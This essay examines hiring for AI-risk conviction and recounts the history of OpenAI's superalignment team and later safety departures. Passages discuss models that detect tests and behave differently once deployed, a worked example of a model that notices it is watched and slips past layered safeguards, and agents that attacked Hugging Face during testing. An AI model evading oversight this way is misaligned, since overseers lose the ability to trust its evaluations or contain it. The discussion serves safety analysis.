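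Believers may have studied the field for longer, which could make them better at the job. Suppose the test reflects this and believers score, on average, half a standard deviation higher than everyone else. The best 10 of the 200 believers then average 2.56, while the best 10 of all 1,000 applicants average 2.83, and about half of those 10 are believers. The filter now lowers the average score of those hired by only 0.27. It can never raise that average, however far ahead the believers are, because the company could have hired the same 10 people without it.

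A filter for belief can improve performance only if believers have an advantage that the skill test misses. They might know which promising experiments other people have already tried without success. With a structured interview, the filter that passes 200 people improves performance if this advantage exceeds about 0.32 standard deviations of performance, and the filter that passes 500 does so above about 0.20. These thresholds account for the believers the company would have hired anyway. They also assume that the company can identify believers correctly, which is doubtful when candidates know what it wants to hear. An employer who suspects that believers know more about past experiments could instead add a question about them to the skill test.

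### Evidence from MATS applicants

MATS has checked some of its own selection methods, including a question that asked the roughly 2,200 applicants to its summer 2026 programme to rank the risks from AI. MATS scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors later ranked the applicants they wanted to work with. Their rankings included 3.8 percent of applicants in the bottom fifth for this score and 15.1 percent of those in the top fifth, and the overall correlation was 0.139.

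The mentors had not yet supervised these applicants, so the figures measure the mentors' preferences and not how well the applicants would do. The score also does not measure conviction, because a well-read sceptic could reproduce the reference order and a believer with unusual views about which risk matters most would get a low score. The number of years applicants had spent on AI safety only weakly predicted the mentors' choices, which is slight evidence against a large hidden advantage from longer study.

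MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on a standard coding test with mentors' ratings of fellows' work in three earlier cohorts. Applicants with high scores were more likely to get a place, but among those who took part, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' overall ratings (correlations between −0.18 and 0.02). Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment (correlations from −0.14 to −0.33).

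A weak programmer probably needed some other strength to get into MATS, such as obvious commitment. Coding skill and commitment would then seem opposed among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants, so this pattern doesn't show that good programmers care less about safety. The selection also hides some of the value of coding skill, because MATS had turned away most of the people who did badly on the test.

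Mentors' ratings can't show how much motive matters, either. Mentors rated fellows separately on skill, execution, safety knowledge and mission alignment, but the four ratings mostly rose and fell together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60 to 69 percent of the variation to a single general impression. A mentor who admires a fellow's experiments probably thinks better of the fellow's motives too.

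Applications are poor predictors of how mentors rate MATS fellows. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education and other features, and for two cohorts added reviewers' ratings of safety motivation. Together, these features accounted for between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. Each analysis covered fewer than 70 fellows, so even the higher figure may overstate how well applications predict the ratings.

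### Evidence from other workplaces

The best-known study in favour of hiring for fit began at Stanford in the 1990s, under James Baron, Diane Burton and Michael Hannan. Researchers asked founders of young Silicon Valley technology firms how they had originally planned to attract, choose and manage staff. Founders with an "engineering" model hired people for skills the firm needed immediately. Those with a "star" model hired for long-term potential, and those with a "commitment" model hired for cultural fit and hoped to keep staff through a sense of belonging.

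In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) followed the firms until June 2001. Of the 156 firms whose founders and chief executives gave full interviews, 49 began with the engineering model, 13 with the star model and 11 with the commitment model. Most of the others had a mixture. Of the 154 firms the researchers could track for failure, 28 failed, none of them with a commitment model. At any given time, commitment firms that were still private were about three times as likely as engineering firms to go public. Once public, however, star firms grew fastest, with market value rising about 6 percent a month faster than at comparable engineering firms, while commitment firms did no better than engineering firms.

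The absence of failures is weaker evidence than it seems, because 11 firms facing the average risk would still have had about a one in ten chance of all surviving. The commitment model also combined hiring for fit with a particular way of keeping staff, so the study can't isolate the effect of hiring. The founders used "fit" to mean how well a recruit would connect with colleagues, which isn't necessarily linked to a forecast about AI. A company can also survive, go public and make its staff rich while its safety team overlooks a serious danger.

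The study may be more relevant to a company considering changing its approach. Firms whose employment model changed after their founding were about three times as likely to fail. Hannan told Stanford GSB (2007) that more bureaucratic models work better as companies grow, but moving to them from a star or commitment model "proves to be dangerous". Anthropic has held a culture interview since its early days and is now a large company, so it might have trouble whether it keeps its approach or changes it.

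Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give a better idea of how fit affects individuals. Researchers distinguish several kinds of fit, and *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) pooled 172 studies of fit with a job, an organisation, a group and a supervisor. Ruth might fit her job and her team perfectly while disagreeing with much of what the company's leaders say about the future.

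*The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, by Arthur, Bell and colleagues, found a correlation of only 0.15 between a person's fit with an organisation and their job performance, across 36 samples and 5,377 people. Fit predicted turnover better, at 0.24. Shared values in particular had a correlation of 0.14 with performance and 0.38 with turnover, but the turnover figure is based on five samples totalling 942 people. None of the performance studies tested job applicants, who have more reason than employees to exaggerate how well they fit.

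Suppose risk belief predicts performance as well as shared values do, with a correlation of 0.14, and is unrelated to scores in a structured interview. Hiring only from the 200 strongest believers would add about 0.20 to expected performance, less than the 0.25 lost by narrowing the pool. Hiring from the strongest 500 would add 0.11 and lose 0.10. The company would do better to reject nobody for lack of belief and rank candidates on a combined score that gives belief a third of the weight of skill. This would raise expected performance from 1.12 to about 1.18. Even this small gain is probably an overestimate, because Arthur and colleagues adjusted their figures upwards to allow for imperfect measurement.

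Neither meta-analysis tests the best argument for conviction, which concerns work that supervisors can't check. Measures of job performance largely reflect what supervisors can see, so a researcher who quietly dropped an awkward result might even get an excellent rating. The turnover figures have a different limitation. Sharing a company's values is a reason to stay, but someone who believes strongly in the risk from AI may leave because he thinks the company has stopped taking it seriously.

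### Which roles favour which criterion

Skill should matter most where a company can quickly tell whether the work is good. A safeguards engineer who builds a poor filter will soon find out, because attackers will get through it or it will block honest customers. The company should require some understanding of the risks the filter addresses, but it has little reason to reject an excellent engineer who thinks extinction is unlikely.

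The skills sought also vary by research area. According to MATS (2026), mentors who study the inner workings of models gave most weight to mathematics and research ability, while those who work on overseeing and controlling AI valued software engineering and working well with others.

Testing for dangerous capabilities requires expert knowledge and a willingness to report bad news. If a model fails to break into a computer system, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor tools. Ruth knows what tools a serious attacker would use, which is a better qualification than a high estimate of the risk. The company can also depend less on her motives by having a second tester repeat part of her work.

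The case for hiring for conviction is strongest in research on systems that don't exist yet, because a researcher can spend years on an elegant problem that turns out to be useless and no customer will complain. DeepMind's preference for recruits who take the risk seriously makes sense for this work, though requiring understanding and giving some extra credit for conviction would exclude fewer good people than requiring conviction. The same applies to the person who chooses the team's problems, but a leader who hires only people who agree may end up with a team that has the same blind spots.

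Strong opinions can be a drawback in a manager. Several growing organisations that yams and colleagues interviewed had found that people with the strongest research vision were often less willing to compromise, and preferred to hire people who worked well with others and had some familiarity with AI safety. Policy staff also need to get along with people who disagree with them. Teichman's interviewees thought policy candidates most often lacked direct experience of government. Whoever writes the published report on a new model also needs the nerve to keep an unwelcome finding in plain words when colleagues want to soften it. An employer can ask candidates for an example of when they did this, then call someone who was there.

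## OpenAI's superalignment team, from recruitment to dissolution

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024, ten months into a four-year programme. The company justified the team by its stated belief that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and assigned it research whose value nobody could quickly check. The case for hiring people with conviction is strongest for this kind of work. Former members, reporters and OpenAI disagree mostly about compute in their accounts of how the team ended.

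### The announcement and the recruits

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade and might lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Models were usually trained by reinforcing the answers that people rated highly, and OpenAI expected this method to fail once people could no longer judge the answers. For example, a programmer can check a short piece of code but may never find the dangerous part of a million lines.

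OpenAI wanted to solve the central technical problems within four years. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align smarter systems. The team would first need to make sure this automated researcher was trustworthy. It would use other AI systems to help people judge the researcher's work, and search the researcher's behaviour and inner workings for signs of trouble. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests could catch them. OpenAI said it would not consider the problem solved until it had convinced other experts in machine learning and safety.

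The announcement committed OpenAI to three of the five propositions: that very capable AI might be near, that it could escape human control, and that technical work could help. It gave no probability of catastrophe, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could have agreed with all of it.

OpenAI wanted applicants who had succeeded in machine learning, and did not ask them to share these beliefs. It told those who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" It expected newcomers to be useful because it considered alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem". In December 2023 it made the same appeal to outside researchers through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and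 $2 million without any previous work on alignment.

The team's core already knew the subject. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said most of his earlier alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). One member called the group the "notkilleveryoneism" team, a nickname that appears in the subheading of Shapira's critical column, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. So OpenAI seems to have started with people who cared about the risk and then advertised for skilled recruits.

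OpenAI also promised its superalignment work a fifth of the compute it had secured so far. The promise helped the company keep people as well as attract them, according to an investigation of Sam Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes it at length in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman had talked about endowing a prize but began to argue for an in-house team in the spring of 2023. They estimated that the promised compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the team "was a pretty effective retention tool".

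### What the team published

The team's first paper came out in December 2023. People may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, mistakes included, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

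(student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model gets when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scored 60 and the ceiling was 90, a student that scored 75 would have recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the training also encouraged it to be confident, even where it disagreed with the supervisor. The methods worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how companies align their products. Burns and colleagues also warned that GPT-4 had learned from text written by capable humans, so the problem may be harder with a superhuman model than the experiment suggests.

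Two more papers appeared after OpenAI dissolved the team. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) broke down GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features, many of which seemed to respond to recognisable patterns in text. But when they replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a reconstruction built from these features, its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

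*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught more of the deliberately planted bugs than experienced human contractors did. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model did alone.

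These results were reasonable for ten months' work, though far from an automated alignment researcher. They also show that the team could experiment on GPT-4, whose internals outside researchers could not examine. CriticGPT had an obvious commercial use too, because OpenAI paid contractors from the same pool to rate answers for ChatGPT's training. But the papers can't show which experiments the team wanted to run and couldn't.

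### What the compute pledge meant

OpenAI promised to spend "20% of the compute we've secured to date" on superintelligence alignment over four years. This fixed the amount as of July 2023, so chips the company acquired later don't increase it. The pledge set no schedule within the four years. It also covered work on the problem in general, rather than reserving the compute for the superalignment team. OpenAI called that team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

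Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, May 2024) is based on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the superalignment team. They said OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and the team's share never came close to 20 percent of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra processors between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests, according to these sources. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither executive answered Kahn's requests for comment, nor did OpenAI.

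One of Kahn's sources said the company had never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, and listed three ways to interpret the promise.

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year, as a share of July 2023 compute | Had OpenAI fallen short by May 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 percent | Yes, as far as this team was concerned |
| 5 percent every year | 5 percent | Uncertain |
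| Very little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1 or 2 percent | Probably not |

If OpenAI meant the last of these, nobody could show before 2027 that it had broken the promise. A team leader negotiating a similar pledge should therefore ask the company to specify how many processors of which type the team will get each quarter, and to name the person who can refuse to provide them.

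In The New Yorker's investigation, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest group of machines, with the worst chips. Tech Brew repeated both claims in its summary. Team members thought that the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

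That figure doesn't show whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the company's total compute was probably growing. If it had tripled since July 2023, 1 to 2 percent of the new total would equal 3 to 6 percent of the old one, which is roughly what the promise requires if read as 5 percent a year. But an old chip does less work per hour than a new one, so a share measured in processor hours would overstate what the team got.

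A conversation that Farrow and Marantz describe between Leike and Murati is more damaging. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If the company had planned to deliver most of the compute later, or had given the rest to other teams working on the same problem, she could have said so. The investigation presents this exchange as its own finding, but Leike spoke to the reporters, so the account may reflect mainly his side.

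In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour its 20 percent compute pledge. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), said the compute was promised for "research on AI safety", a much broader category than superintelligence alignment. Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI told the senators it was committed to safety and that the 20 percent had always been for safety work throughout the company. Altman repeated this publicly on August 1, writing that the compute was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

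The original announcement only partly supports him. OpenAI expected several teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence, but it described work on the safety of current products, including misuse and bias, as separate from that effort. If OpenAI counts ChatGPT's filters towards the 20 percent, it is meeting a different and easier commitment than the one it announced.

### The board crisis and the April dismissals

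OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, a board member, voted to fire him and told him the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever apologised and lost his seat. Sutskever remained employed by OpenAI until May 2024 but never went back to work there, according to Kahn, whose sources denied reports that he was still leading the superalignment team remotely.

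Sutskever testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before Altman was fired, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If so, Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, already had doubts about Altman when OpenAI announced the team.

Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the compute shortage grew worse after the board crisis, while a sixth said the team had been short from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since an existing shortage can get worse. But if the sixth source is right, the team lacked compute even while Sutskever, its co-leader, was chief scientist and sat on the board, so his later loss of influence can't have been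 the original cause.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to a person with knowledge of the matter cited by The Information. Both had co-written the weak-to-strong paper. Aschenbrenner was still on the superalignment team and was an ally of Sutskever. Izmailov had moved to research on reasoning, so his dismissal is weaker evidence of how the company treated the team. The Information could not establish what either man had allegedly leaked.

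Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that June, summarised in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's protections against foreign theft of its models and research secrets "egregiously insufficient". After a major security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi adds that, according to Aschenbrenner, HR called it racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage.

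Several months later, OpenAI objected to a document on safety and security that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. He says he had removed everything sensitive and sharing such drafts was normal. The company reportedly pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he considered public knowledge. He says the company told him that the earlier security memo was why it was firing him instead of just warning him again.

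Aschenbrenner said that before OpenAI dismissed him, a lawyer asked whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had done during the board crisis. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment.

He had good reason to present himself as a whistleblower, and a company may reasonably punish someone who shares confidential plans. In both accounts he gave a document to outsiders, but they differ on whether it contained secrets. If the lawyer did ask about the whole team's loyalty, however, some people at OpenAI had begun to see a research group as a political faction. That would have made it harder for the group to get anything from management, however good its experiments were.

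### The resignations

Sutskever announced his departure on May 14, 2024. Leike announced his the same day, writing only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024), and gave his reasons on May 17. By then other safety researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had also left.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. In the line newspapers quoted most, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, he also thought the company should put much more effort into security, monitoring, preparedness and the effects of AI on society. Most of these were other teams' responsibilities, so his objections went beyond his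 own team's resources.

Leike ended with an appeal to the colleagues he was leaving, telling them to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity their work deserved (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He seems to have thought that too few people at OpenAI really believed in what they were building, and that a change in culture could still help.

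In his farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". This is weak evidence of what he believed, because under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, people who criticised the company could lose their equity, and departing founders tend to be polite anyway. The New Yorker reported that in 2023 Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman, and had concluded that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AGI.

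OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. It said this would integrate their work more deeply with the rest of its research. OpenAI told Axios that the change had begun "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). According to techyes, The Verge had reported that John Schulman, a co-founder who had backed Altman during the board crisis, would take over Leike's responsibilities.

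Altman conceded that Leike was right and that the company had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer reply. They said the company was willing to delay releases for safety, and called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theorizing about how to make future ones safe.

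A reasonable argument for dissolving a separate safety team is that researchers who sit with the people training the next model can find its faults early and get their fixes adopted. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this possibility seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Axios pointed out that Google and Meta had also spread safety staff among other teams. The drawback is that dispersed researchers answer to managers with products to finish, and when processors are short, nobody at the budget meeting has the sole job of requesting more for safety work.

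### Where the people and the research went

Leike moved to Anthropic (digidai, *The Breaking Point*, 2025), where he continued to work on alignment. Sutskever left to found his own AI company (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). The company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build the technology that the superalignment team worried about. Two months after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner published a long manifesto predicting rapid progress in AI. He then based a hedge fund's investment strategy on its argument. Fortune (2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion.

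All three men expected superhuman AI soon and had worked on making it safe. One joined a rival's safety staff, another started a competitor, and the third invested in the AI boom. An employer who had selected them for that belief could not have used it to predict what they would do next.

After the team dissolved, its research continued more easily than its plan. OpenAI had released the code for its weak-to-strong experiments, and other researchers took up the question. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supplies some of the missing theory by proving limits on how far a strong student's errors can depart from its supervisor's. It also warns that a student that trains too long on weak labels will start to copy the supervisor's mistakes. A better-calibrated supervisor, one whose confidence more closely matches how often it is right, produces a better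 student.

OpenAI continued to do alignment research, and in 2026 it was advertising for people to demonstrate how AI could go badly wrong. But it no longer presented the work as a single programme with a deadline. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker reporters asked to meet researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Given the job advertisements, the representative was either wrong or rejecting the label. Still, the reply suggests how much the company's public language had changed since 2023, when the announcement it used for recruiting warned of human extinction.

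### Why the team ended

A disagreement about strategy is the best-supported explanation, because both sides described one. Leike wanted a large effort on future systems, while Altman and Brockman stressed learning from models OpenAI was already building. This could explain every refusal without anyone acting in bad faith, since an executive can sincerely believe that superintelligence might kill everyone and still think that this quarter's processors will do more good if used for the next model.

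The broken promise explains the team's bitterness better than it explains the shortage. Whatever the wording permitted, OpenAI had used a striking number to persuade people to join and stay, but its executives gave the team no plan for reaching it. A researcher who had turned down another job because of that number would feel cheated by an allocation that might otherwise have just seemed small.

Losing Sutskever probably hurt the team, but the only evidence comes from anonymous sources, one of whom disputes the timing. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the team's share of compute for each quarter. A steep fall after November 2023 would suggest that losing Sutskever's support hurt the team, while a share that was low throughout would suggest that OpenAI had never accepted the team's priorities.

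The 25 people who remained went through an ordinary reorganisation, but that is a poor explanation for the rest of what happened, even if the integration began before the resignations. TIME (2024) called superalignment the most ambitious of OpenAI's three safety teams, and the company could have kept it going under Schulman, who was taking over Leike's duties anyway. OpenAI instead dissolved the team and gave up its four-year programme.

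Hiring is not the problem in any of these explanations, and a different hiring policy would not have got the team more compute. Its members produced good research, and no account of the dispute suggests that they were too frightened to be useful or too sceptical to care.

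## Resignations, reorganisations and dismissals at OpenAI since mid-2024

After dissolving the superalignment team, OpenAI reorganised its safety staff several more times, and some of their leaders left. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face. Several of these events were about other issues, such as advertising or a military contract, rather than catastrophic risk.

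Resignations, reorganisations and dismissals are also evidence of different things. A reorganisation shows how executives want to arrange the work, but the researchers may continue the same experiments under a new manager. Published resignation statements show why people left, or at least the reasons they were willing to give in public. A dismissal shows that the company objected to something, but outsiders often have only the company's word for what it was.

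| Date | Event | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team | Preparing for very capable AI, freedom to publish |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team | Management |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig resigned | Advertising and users' privacy |
| March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski resigned | Surveillance and autonomous weapons |
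| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left and OpenAI merged safety with research | Management |
| October 2026 | David Robinson resigned | Catastrophic risk |
| October 2026 | OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni | Confidentiality, in a dispute over work on catastrophic risk |

### Reorganisations

Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which thought about policies to help both the company and society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI closed the team when he left. Brundage said that one of his reasons for leaving was the limits on what he could publish. He also disagreed with Sam Altman about China. Brundage wanted the US and China to cooperate on AI safety, and warned that a "zero-sum mentality" would make people more likely to cut corners.

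Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, made a similar complaint about publishing. He told Fortune (2024) in August that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The complaint is more credible because two former employees made it, but both studied the consequences of very capable AI, and an honest paper on that subject can easily embarrass the company. A researcher who worked on improving a filter, for example, might never have noticed the problem. Kokotajlo also suspected that other safety researchers had resigned because they thought, as he did, that OpenAI was close to building AGI and not ready for it, though he said he couldn't speak for all of them.

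In 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to other work. A former senior employee said that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". In May 2024 the company set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical safety decisions. As senior safety staff left or changed jobs, more depended on this committee, and outsiders could see little of its work.

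Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on September 25, 2024, the same day Mira Murati announced she was leaving. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

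Mission Alignment was trying to keep OpenAI and its public focused on the company's mission, not to align models, but several reports treated its disbanding as the end of a technical safety team. Gizmodo guessed that the team was the successor to superalignment. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, wrote that it had worked on making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", and attributed that description to OpenAI. The company may therefore have caused some of the confusion, and the team's name added to it.

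The dates also suggest that Mission Alignment was not the superalignment team's successor. OpenAI had moved the remaining superalignment researchers to other research groups in May 2024, four months before Altman announced Mission Alignment. Closing Mission Alignment, a seven-person team that promoted the mission, is therefore very little evidence of how much technical alignment research OpenAI was doing. It may be some evidence of whether executives still wanted a separate group to remind them of the mission, but a company could also reasonably decide that everyone should do that.

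The July 2026 reorganisation affected far more of the safety work. Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 and had run its safety systems group since 2024. His work included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent head.

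Stan says in one sentence that Heidecke left after the restructuring and in another that he left before it. If he left after, he may have been objecting to the loss of independence. If he left before, OpenAI may simply have been filling the gap. Without a stated reason from Heidecke, his departure is poor evidence for either explanation.

The merger may bring safety staff into closer contact with other researchers, the advantage OpenAI claimed for dispersing the superalignment team. But a disagreement between a safety manager and a research manager may now end with Glaese, whereas previously it was more likely to reach someone further up who would have heard both sides. Glaese could still settle every such dispute in favour of safety. Outsiders would need to know how often safety staff can take a disagreement past her, and they can't learn that from the new job title. Stan adds that this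 was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

Achiam also left OpenAI in July, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He had been chief futurist for about five months.

### Resignations over other harms

Hitzig, a research scientist, announced in a New York Times essay in February 2026 that she had resigned because OpenAI was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reported that she thought users had given the chatbot an "archive of human candor" and that she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. OpenAI said it would label advertisements and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers.

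OpenAI's answer doesn't fully meet her objection, because she was predicting the company's future conduct. She expected the promises to weaken because advertising "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Even if OpenAI is keeping every promise today, she could still be right about 2028. A better test would be whether the company relaxes its rules as it comes to depend on advertising revenue.

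Many safety researchers reason the same way about releases, fearing that a company will set a sensible threshold for dangerous capabilities and then loosen it when a rival is about to launch a better model. But a person could agree with everything Hitzig wrote and still think the chance of human extinction is zero, so her resignation is evidence about commercial pressure at OpenAI, not about her colleagues' fear of catastrophe.

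Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and not on a safety team, resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" deserved more deliberation than they got. She said she was concerned more about the process than about particular executives, and that she had "deep respect" for Altman and the team. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons."

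These two statements are compatible, since OpenAI could have drawn the right lines in a hurry and Kalinowski could object to the hurry. Her case involves the use of AI as a weapon, one of the routes to catastrophe that worry experts, but she described a lack of legal and human control over particular uses.

Gizmodo also lists Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health and left about a year after Brundage. At OpenAI, "safety" covers both research on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager and research on whether a model might escape human control, so a headline about a departing safety leader could refer to someone in either field.

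### Robinson's argument against trial and error

Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had led transparency work on the company's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). During his three and a half years there, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

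Robinson's argument starts from what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment". The company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response, so the problems have to happen first. Robinson accepted that OpenAI had thrived this way, but he wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable.

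An invented example shows why this could matter even if OpenAI learned well from each mistake. Suppose the company starts with one serious failure a year and its fixes halve the rate every year, but the damage per failure triples every year. Expected damage then grows by half each year. After five years, OpenAI would have a serious failure only about once every 32 years, and could truthfully say that its record had improved enormously. But each failure would do 243 times as much damage, so the expected damage per year would be about 7.6 times what it was at the start, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to learn from it.

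Robinson pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from attacking Hugging Face. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he considered such mistakes typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate", and called an environment where they could happen "no place to grow artificial minds" that might be smarter than people. The July break-in supports him because it happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, and caution only about what it sold to customers would not have prevented it.

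He also thought the AI industry had not defined alignment, much less achieved it. And he worried that models were getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently once in use. This second worry bears directly on his old job, because a launch report can describe every test accurately and still mislead readers if the model detected the tests.

Robinson wanted frontier companies to work more like nuclear power plants and the aviation industry. He called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The layers are meant to stop an ordinary human mistake from turning into a disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

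Redundancy helps a lot when safeguards fail for different reasons. If each of three safeguards misses 1 dangerous action in 100, and they fail independently, all three will miss only 1 in a million. But if in 1 case in 1,000 the model recognises that people are watching and behaves in a way that gets past all three, the combined miss rate rises to about 1 in 1,000, roughly a thousand times worse. Nuclear engineers also plan for shared causes of failure, such as a flood that knocks out every backup generator, but a capable model might study the safeguards before it acts.

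The comparison has other weaknesses. Engineers understand reactor physics far better than anyone understands the workings of a large AI model, and Robinson himself thinks the field has not defined what it is trying to achieve. He seems to have seen this problem, because The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he also called for a new science of keeping dangerous autonomous systems under control. Aviation became safe partly through trial and error, as investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their procedures. Robinson can reply that a plane crash kills at most a few hundred people and everyone else can learn from it. That reply works only if an AI failure could be much worse, so this part of his case does depend on catastrophic risk.

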